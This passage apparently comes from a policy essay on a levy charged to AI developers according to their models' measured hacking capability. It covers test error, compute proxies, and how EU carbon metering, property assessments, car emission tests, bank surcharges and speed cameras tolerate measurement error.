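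Raising the charge is a poor substitute for lowering the evidence standard. Under the 95% rule, a 53% model has a 21% chance of being charged, so its developer expects to pay 21 million dollars. The agency would have to raise the charge to about 470 million to bring that expected payment back to 100 million. The developer of a 60% model, which is charged 88% of the time, would then expect to pay more than 400 million.

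Kaplow's basic model assumes that acts not classed as harmful do no damage to others, which fits the levy badly. An AI model that truly passes 48% of hacking tasks is probably almost as dangerous as one that passes 52%. If its developer withholds it for fear of a wrong bill, society avoids nearly as much harm as if the model had been over the line. A false positive just below an arbitrary line is therefore mostly a legal wrong, and may do society little or no harm. That weakens the economic argument for a wide guard band above the line, though not the legal principle that people should owe only what the statute says. The cost rule makes most sense when the line marks a real jump in danger, such as the point where models can first complete a whole attack without help.

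### The case for caution and the case for innovation

People who worry most about catastrophic misuse will think M is far larger than F. Jackson and colleagues want governments and developers to identify thresholds for intolerable cyber risk before harm occurs at scale, though they do not propose a tax. Waiting for actual attacks to provide proof would mean accepting the damage they cause. Kaplow's framework supports weak evidence standards when the damage would be extreme, the threat of a penalty would readily prevent it, and little useful activity is at risk.

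If random error is the only problem, a large M does not justify charging everyone. Even if a missed model cost 999 times as much as a wrong bill, the agency should start charging at a score of about 39% after one run, because random error is very unlikely to push a taxable model's score below that. Bias is a bigger threat to a cautious agency, because a small token budget could lower a score by more than the whole guard band. Money spent on drawing out a model's full ability would therefore prevent more misses than a wider band would.

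Jackson and colleagues also give a reason not to act on weak evidence. They find that many industry thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence of harm. They propose combining test results with information about attackers and defences in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. The network might give a better estimate of M, but a developer could dispute every link, so it would be hard to use for individual tax bills.

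The innovation argument depends on F being large. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argues that a tax on computing power would raise the cost of AI, discourage smaller firms from adopting it and push investment abroad. American productivity is officially projected to grow 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s, and ITIF expects AI to be central to closing that gap. If the models that might be wrongly charged contribute much to growth, the public loses far more from a wrong charge than their developers do.

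Most of that is an argument against the tax itself, because a correct bill raises costs as much as a wrong one, and F includes only the damage from wrong ones. ITIF was also criticising a tax on computing power in general, whereas the example levy would fall only on models that score well at hacking.

Investment moving abroad affects both costs. If developers leave because of a charge, the country loses useful work, which raises F. The harm may continue from elsewhere, which lowers M because the charge would not have prevented it. A legislature could tax every model offered in the country, wherever its developer is based, so that a developer who moved would escape the tax only by giving up its customers in that country. Attackers could still use models offered only abroad.

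Under Kaplow's framework, strong evidence is worth requiring when a charge would discourage a lot of useful activity, the harm is small and the threat of a charge would prevent little of it. For profitable frontier models, a $100 million charge might neither prevent much harm nor discourage much useful work. An agency could then reasonably charge a developer when the probability that its model has the dangerous capability is at least 50%, which is also the easiest rule to defend in court.

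### A noisy score or a distant proxy

A tax on training compute would avoid most of the random error in test scores, because two careful accountants using the same rules and records should reach nearly the same count. But compute is only a proxy for the ability to hack.

Which measure leads to fewer costly mistakes depends on whether compute predicts hacking ability more accurately than the test measures it. Two invented cases use the earlier values of $10 million for F and $90 million for M. In both, the agency sets the threshold for the charge either at a test score of 50% or at the amount of compute that produced that score when the law took effect.

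In the first year, all developers use similar methods, and compute predicts hacking ability with a standard error of 2 points. The agency runs its test once with a small token budget, which lowers every score by 5 points. One model has a true capability of 54% and another has 46%. The test misses the 54% model 61% of the time, while compute misses it 2% of the time. The agency rarely charges the 46% model under either measure.

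Three years later, one developer uses a tenth of the original compute to build a model that passes 54% of the hacking tasks. Another uses a great deal of compute on a model for scientific data that passes only 30%. The compute rule misses the first model and charges the second. The agency now runs the test eight times, with enough tokens to remove the bias. The test misses the first model 7% of the time and almost never charges the second.

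| Expected cost of errors for the two models | Capability test | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| First year: similar methods, weak test | $55m | $2m |
| Three years later: different methods, better test | $6m | $100m |

In the first year, errors from using compute would have cost less than those from even the better test, which would have cost about 7 million dollars. But compute keeps this advantage only while developers train their models in similar ways. Early regulations counted the compute used in pre-training, the main stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Brundage and colleagues note that later training and the compute a model uses while answering have since become more important.

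Counting compute also involves errors. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates include only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations on the final run and 3 × 10²⁴ on those other activities. Its model is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ if only the final run is counted and above it if the other activities are included, so the definition would determine whether the developer owed a tax that started at that threshold.

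Developers could take advantage of a narrow definition of what counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its developer reported direct costs of less than 6 million dollars, which left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to teach DeepSeek-V3. Under a compute tax, a company could put most of the compute into a "teacher" model that doesn't count toward the tax. Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer spends on a project, including failed versions.

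Even then, part of the compute count would be an estimate. A developer that buys answers from another company's model often cannot know how much compute produced them. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates and have regulators set acceptable margins of error. They would exclude the compute used to train openly available models that a developer downloads for free, partly because nobody may know how much was used. A company could therefore start with a powerful free model, train it a little more on hacking, and report a very small total. A capability test would avoid this problem because it measures the finished model.

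Both taxes can discourage safety work. Running dangerous-capability tests uses compute, so Casper and colleagues would exempt activities from the compute tax if their only purpose is to reduce risks to society. They would require a justification that auditors can check, because developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work. No exemption this simple is available under a capability tax, where a developer's own thorough testing can raise its tax by revealing a higher score.

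The agency could also use compute to choose which models to test and charge only on the score. The cost rule gives a rough idea of where to set the compute threshold. Testing a harmless model costs perhaps $1 million, including the developer's staff time and security, which is far less than the cost of billing its developer by mistake. If missing a dangerous model costs $90 million, the agency should test any model with more than about a 1% chance of being over the line. This favors a much lower compute threshold than a compute tax would need, along with other ways of selecting models for testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate triggers for particular hazards, which could catch a small model trained specifically to hack.

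## How much error existing levies and legal limits accept

Governments already base charges and penalties on imperfect measurements. A power station in the European Union pays for an estimated amount of carbon dioxide, and a homeowner in Texas pays tax on an estimate of what the house would sell for. Carbon markets, property taxes, car taxes, bank regulation and traffic enforcement each handle error differently, and a legislature designing a capability levy could borrow from all of them.

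### Fuel and emissions in the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System requires power stations, factories and airlines to hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. At 80 euros an allowance, a plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year needs allowances worth 400 million euros, four times the dollar figure for the example levy's charge.

Most plants calculate their emissions by metering the fuel they burn and multiplying the amount by factors for the fuel's energy and carbon content. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) limits the uncertainty in the amount metered over the year. It defines uncertainty as a 95% interval that includes both systematic and random error, so a limit of ±1.5% corresponds to a standard error of about 0.75%.

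The four tiers for ordinary fuels allow errors of ±7.5%, ±5%, ±2.5% and ±1.5%. Plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year must normally meet the strictest tier, and small plants can use looser ones. The loosest limit for gas burned off in flares, which is hard to meter, is ±17.5%. Operators pay for the metered amount, with nothing added or deducted for uncertainty. At the plant that emits 5 million tonnes, an error of 1.5% is worth 6 million euros.

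An operator can use a looser tier if better equipment would cost more than the accuracy is worth. The regulation puts a price on accuracy:

**Yearly benefit = (current uncertainty − required uncertainty) × yearly emissions × €80**

If a plant emits 1 million tonnes a year from one fuel and meters that fuel to within 2.5%, improving the accuracy to 1.5% is valued at 1% of those emissions. That is 10,000 tonnes, or 800,000 euros a year at 80 euros a tonne. The operator has to buy the better meter if it costs less than that per year.

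The same rule would favour a lot of repeated testing under the example levy's proportional charge. If the 200 tasks are the legal standard, going from one run to eight narrows the 95% interval from about ±4.9 points to ±1.7. At 2 million dollars a point, that improvement is worth more than 6 million dollars, while the seven extra runs cost about 14,000 dollars. Kaplow's argument about accuracy suggests that this overstates the benefit, because unpredictable errors that average out barely affect what developers do. But the runs cost so little that even a small benefit would justify them.

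An independent verifier checks each operator's report, and the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires the operator to correct every misstatement the verifier points out, however small. Metering uncertainty within the permitted limits does not count as a misstatement. The verifier normally rejects the report if uncorrected mistakes exceed 5% of total emissions, or 2% for the largest plants. The authority then makes its own estimate, using assumptions that avoid any underestimate, so an operator with poor records tends to pay more.

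Under the European Union directive that governs the system, an operator that hands over too few allowances pays a penalty of 100 euros for each missing tonne and still owes the missing allowances. The penalty rate rises with inflation.

In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how this penalty applies to honest mistakes. Nordzucker, a German sugar company, had left 2,673 tonnes of emissions from drying sugar-beet pulp out of its report for 2005. A verifier approved the report, and the company surrendered allowances for all the emissions it listed. The authority found the omission after the deadline. Nordzucker corrected the report and supplied the missing allowances, but the authority still fined it 106,920 euros, at the rate of 40 euros a tonne that applied in the system's first years.

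The court ruled that the automatic penalty does not apply when an operator has covered all the emissions in a verified report, even if the report later proves too low. Member states can set other penalties for such cases. A capability levy could follow the same principle, so that a developer that had paid the levy based on an official test would owe the difference if the result were later corrected, but no fine.

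### Assessed house values

Most American property taxes are a percentage of what an assessor thinks a property is worth. Officials check these assessments against recent sale prices. A house assessed at $270,000 that sells for $300,000 has an assessment-to-price ratio of 0.90.

The usual measure of error is the coefficient of dispersion, which is the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of the median. If five houses have ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median is 1.0, the average distance from it is 0.12, and the coefficient is 12.

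The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) publishes acceptable ranges. They are voluntary, and the *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013) yields to any conflicting law. *IAAO Standards* summarizes the ranges as 5 to 10 for houses in newer, uniform areas, 5 to 15 for houses in older, mixed areas, and 5 to 25 for vacant land. The ranges have a lower limit because a very small figure may mean that assessors copied the prices of houses that sold and left the values of neighbouring houses unchanged. The ratios then look excellent but don't show how accurately the other houses were valued, much as a model's score on a leaked task shows little about how it does on new ones.

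The Texas Comptroller's *2025 Appraisal District Ratio Study* (2026) reports a coefficient of dispersion of 11.83 for 177 houses in Colorado County, which is within the accepted range for older areas. About 70% of the ratios were within 10% of the median, but 16% (28 houses) were more than 25% away from it. Some of this spread comes from the sale prices, since buyers sometimes overpay or get a bargain.

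When the spread is too large, the consequences fall mainly on local government. Colorado accepts a coefficient of up to 20.99 for vacant land, according to San Matteo Data Analytics' *Arapahoe County 2025 Property Assessment Study*, and the state's board can order a failing county to reassess. In Idaho, the results affect how much tax the Boise school district may levy, according to the Idaho State Tax Commission. An individual owner can appeal, usually by citing the sale prices of similar houses.

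Assessors also check whether errors favour one group of owners. They divide the average ratio by an average that gives expensive properties more weight. According to Santa Fe County's *IAAO Standards*, a result above 1.03 tends to indicate that owners of cheap properties pay too much relative to owners of expensive ones. In the Texas county, the result was 1.03 for houses and 1.06 for commercial buildings.

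A capability levy would need a similar check, because a small token budget lowers the scores of the newest models more than those of older ones. Each year the agency could retest a few weak and strong models with a much larger budget. If the weak models' scores rose from 20% to 22% and the strong models' from 50% to 65%, a levy based on the ordinary test would undercharge the developers of the strongest models.

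### Laboratory tests of cars

Many European countries tax cars according to the grams of carbon dioxide they emit per kilometre in a laboratory test. The carmaker declares a figure, and a single test can confirm it if the result is at least 1% below that figure. Otherwise a second test follows, then a third if necessary, and the average of all the tests is compared with the declared figure. The rules fix the number of tests and the margins in advance, so a carmaker can't keep retesting until it gets a lucky result.

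Until 2017, new car models went through the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a gentle 20-minute drive on rollers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024) compared official results with fuel records that drivers had posted on a German website. It found that official emissions fell by 19.5% on the NEDC scale between 2009 and 2022 cars, while emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%, less than a third as much. Under a corrective tax based on official results, much of the reward would have gone to improvements that existed only in the laboratory.

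The carmakers' association ACEA objected that these fuel records are not fully representative. It told Euractiv that laboratory tests are mainly meant to let customers compare vehicles (*Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). That is a fair defence of the tests as consumer information, but a tax per gram also depends on how much the cars' emissions differ.

The replacement, the WLTP, is longer and includes faster driving. ICCT converted the WLTP results of the 2022 cars to the NEDC scale by dividing them by 1.21, so a car rated at 100 grams under the old test would typically get 121 under the new one. A country that kept its tax bands unchanged would therefore have raised taxes on cars that were no dirtier than before. Britain adopted the new figures for car taxes in April 2020. Cars already registered kept their old figures, and the government temporarily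 cut most company-car rates by up to two percentage points for cars taxed under the new test.

Engineers could run both tests on the same car, or simulate one test from the results of the other. A capability levy would lack this advantage once its old tasks had become too easy for the models.

The WLTP brought official figures closer to road emissions, but the gap has started to grow again. In the Netherlands, it shrank from 2018 to 2022 and has since widened for petrol and diesel cars, according to TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute. New cars carry devices that record fuel use, and EU law requires the Commission to monitor the data so that official figures stay representative, as the European Environment Agency explains. The Commission's comparison, reported by Auto Express, found an overall gap of about 20%.

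The error is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or a petrol engine. The official figure assumes that drivers cover a certain share of the distance on electricity, but in practice they charge the battery much less often than this assumes. Estimates of road emissions range from 3.5 times the official figure in the Commission's comparison to six times in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The group puts average road emissions at 145 grams for plug-in hybrids and 169 for conventional cars. If the official figures are a sixth of the road figure for the hybrids and 17% below it for the conventional cars, they are about 24 and 141 grams. A tax per gram of official emissions would then tax a plug-in hybrid about a sixth as much as a conventional car, although it emits 86% as much on the road.

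The EU is correcting the electric share it assumes for plug-in hybrids in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. A higher tax rate could offset a uniform gap of 20%, but no single rate can correct a gap that is small for one kind of car and very large for another. The effect of a small token budget is closer to the second case because it differs from one AI model to another.

### Scored bands for global banks

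The largest international banks must hold extra capital because their failure could damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores them on measures of size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other banks and how hard they would be to replace. For most measures, the score reflects the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percent.

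The surcharge starts at a score of 130 and rises with each band of 100 points, usually by half a percentage point, from 1% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 3.5%. A bank with $1 trillion in these assets therefore needs another $5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230. The bank keeps this money, so the surcharge isn't a tax, but capital from shareholders usually costs more than borrowing. If the difference were 5 percentage points a year, the one-point rise in score would cost the bank $250 million annually.

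The formula includes no margin for error, even though exchange rates and other banks' behaviour can change a bank's score. The rules allow supervisors to override the result only in exceptional cases. The main known weakness is that most of the measures have traditionally used balance sheets from a single date, the end of the financial year. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow, 2022) found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at the end of the year, which lowers their surcharges. The cuts were larger at banks with more to gain. In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

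A yearly capability test on a known date would encourage similar behaviour, because a developer could offer a restricted version of its model in the month of the test and restore the full version afterwards. The agency could discourage this by choosing test dates at random and charging for the most capable version the developer offered during the year.

In July 2023, the US Federal Reserve proposed shrinking the steps in its own version of the surcharge from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1. For the bank with $1 trillion of assets, crossing a boundary would then require $1 billion of extra capital instead of $5 billion.

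### Speed cameras and breath tests

Traffic police make allowances in the driver's favour. In Germany, they deduct 3 km/h from readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones, so a reading of 54 km/h counts as 51 km/h. British police guidance suggests acting when a driver is at least 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which means 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. This margin covers more than camera error, and officers may still act at lower speeds.

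In England and Wales, a suspected drunk driver gives two breath samples at the police station, and only the lower reading counts. Under the long-standing limit of 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, prosecutors have normally acted only at 40 or more.

These are guard bands, and they make sense where a wrong conviction seems worse than a missed offence. Copying their details into an AI levy would be risky. If the agency ran the example levy's fixed tasks twice and counted only the lower score, the developer of a 52% model would escape the threshold charge 38% of the time, compared with 21% for a single run. Averaging the two scores would lower that to about 13%.

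German courts accept a reading from an approved, calibrated device without a detailed technical examination, unless the driver gives a concrete reason to doubt it. In 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that drivers are in principle entitled to see measurement information that the authorities hold outside the case file, so they can look for such a reason. An AI developer would want the same access, but showing it the tasks and its model's attempts would reveal the secret test.

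### The tolerances side by side

The table compares the errors allowed in these systems with the errors in AI tests. The bills for hacking tests use the proportional charge of $2 million per point. In the rows for one and eight runs, the true capability is 50%. The bill for the time horizon uses a fixed rate per hour.

| Measurement | Error accepted or found | Effect on the amount owed |
|---|---|---|
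| Fuel, largest EU plants | ±1.5% (95% interval) | ±1.5% |
| Fuel, loosest ordinary tier | ±7.5% (95% interval) | ±7.5% |
| House values, older areas | Average deviation of up to 15% | Average error of up to 15% |
| Conventional cars, WLTP | Road emissions roughly 14–20% above the test | Depends on the country's tax bands |
| Plug-in hybrids, WLTP | Road emissions 3.5 to 6 times the test | Depends on the country's tax bands |
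| Global bank scores | No margin | Usually 0.5% of risk-weighted assets in extra capital at a boundary |
| Speed, Germany | 3 km/h or 3% deducted | Can cancel or reduce a fine |
| Hacking test, one run | ±6.9 points (95% interval) | ±14% |
| Hacking test, eight runs, tasks are the standard | ±1.7 points (95% interval) | ±3.5% |
| Hacking test, 2.5 million tokens instead of 50 million | 23 points too low | 37% too low |
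| Time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 | −56% to +450% |

An error in points must be divided by the pass rate to express it as a percentage of the bill. For a model with a 50% pass rate, an error of 6.9 points is 14% of the bill. For a model at 20%, a single run has a smaller error of about 5.5 points, but this is 28% of a much smaller bill.

A 1.5% error in measuring fuel is also a 1.5% error in carbon dioxide, other things being equal. A pass rate only ranks models, so a 14% error in it doesn't mean that the agency has misjudged hacking ability by 14%. The last column therefore compares errors in bills, not errors in measuring danger.

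The property figure is less strict than it looks because it is an average, whereas the fuel limits are 95% intervals. If the ratios followed a bell curve, a coefficient of 15 would correspond to a 95% interval of about ±37%. The random error in a single run of the hacking test is modest by that standard, and eight runs on fixed tasks would satisfy the EU's ±5% tier for fuel. Reaching ±1.5% at a pass rate of 50% would take about 43 runs, which would cost 86,000 dollars at the roughly 2,000 dollars a run that AISI's prices imply.

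### Whether large errors are fatal

Property taxes show that a tax can survive errors as large as those in AI tests, at least when the errors are random. England's council tax goes further than the American examples by placing every home in one of eight bands according to what it would have sold for in April 1991, even if the home was built last year. The tax has lasted for more than thirty years despite large changes in relative house prices.

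Property taxes survive assessment errors partly because each error costs the owner little. With a 1% tax, the owner of a $300,000 house assessed 25% too high pays an extra $750 a year, which is rarely worth a long court case. Local governments also usually decide how much money they need and divide it among the properties, so the errors have little effect on total revenue.

This tolerance has limits. In 2020, a Delaware court held that the state's three counties had broken the law by taxing property on assessments made between 1974 and 1987. The values were out of date, and because prices had risen faster in some places than in others, owners of similarly valuable homes were paying different amounts.

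Car taxes survive for other reasons. Buyers can look up the official figure and the tax before they choose a car. Competing carmakers take the same test, and the tax is legally based on the laboratory result, so an owner can't demand a refund by showing that the car uses less fuel on the road. Although this makes the tax legally secure, the official figure for plug-in hybrids is so far from road emissions that the tax barely works as a charge on their pollution.

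A capability levy would have some of the car tax's legal protection if the statute defined the test precisely, but it would have much less room for error than the property tax. Perhaps a dozen developers would pay it, each with good lawyers and up to 100 million dollars at stake, so they would have good reason to contest errors that a homeowner would ignore.

### Conditions a capability levy could meet

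The most important condition is a reference procedure fixed in law, and a legislature could write one now. Keeping it up to date would be harder, because a hacking test may be useful for only a year or two, whereas the NEDC lasted for decades. The legislature would probably have to let the agency update the details, as the EU does with its emissions rules. The European Commission amended the monitoring regulation five times between 2020 and 2024.

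The uncertainty also has to be known and bounded. An agency could already do this for random error on a fixed set of tasks. It could also run one old, openly available model in every round of testing, much as EU plants have their meters calibrated. If that model's score changed by more than chance would explain, the agency would look for a faulty server or grader before sending any tax bills.

That check would not reveal how much more a new model could do with better elicitation. Most of the other systems have an independent measurement to compare with the official one. Assessors have sale prices, emissions verifiers have fuel invoices, and car regulators have on-board fuel meters. Until 2015, some British drivers could challenge a breath test result with a blood or urine sample. The main check on a test of a model's hacking ability is a more thorough test, which may also miss some of that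 ability. Nobody can currently put a reliable upper bound on this error.

Measurement error should not favour one side, and a capability levy would fail this condition today. The EU requires that emissions figures be "neither systematically nor knowingly inaccurate". Weak elicitation systematically lowers scores, and a developer that does not disclose better settings it knows about is lowering them knowingly. Larger budgets and independent testing teams would reduce the problem, but the agency could not show that they had eliminated it. Governments already collect car taxes that fail the same condition.

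A right to correction is feasible, though the need for secrecy makes it harder. The agency could keep a complete record of every attempt, as EU operators keep their emissions data for at least ten years. It could also let an independent expert examine the sealed tasks and report to the court, without showing them to the developer. A court might not accept this arrangement, because it gives a developer less access than a German driver can get.

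The effect of an error on the tax owed should also be in proportion to the size of the error. The proportional charge meets this condition reasonably well, but the threshold charge does not unless the legislature replaces its single jump with smaller steps or a gradual increase.

The EU's emissions rules suggest another way to soften a threshold. A fuel supplier that exceeds the limit for its monitoring category can stay in that category if it had not exceeded the limit in the previous five years and can show that it won't again. A capability levy could charge only after two consecutive years above the line. With one run a year on new tasks, the chance of wrongly charging the developer of a 48% model would fall from 29% to about 8%. But the developer of a 52% model would avoid the levy about half the time, and no developer would pay for its first year above the line.

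A new levy can also start without charging anyone. For more than two years after the EU's border charge on the carbon in imports such as steel and cement began in October 2023, importers only had to report emissions. The European Commission considered how new the task was when it set the verification rules in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025), and it allowed for changes to the permitted error as experience grew. An AI agency could send developers trial bills for two years and publish how far the scores moved when it repeated the tests, replaced the tasks or raised the token budget. Developers could challenge the method during that time without paying first.
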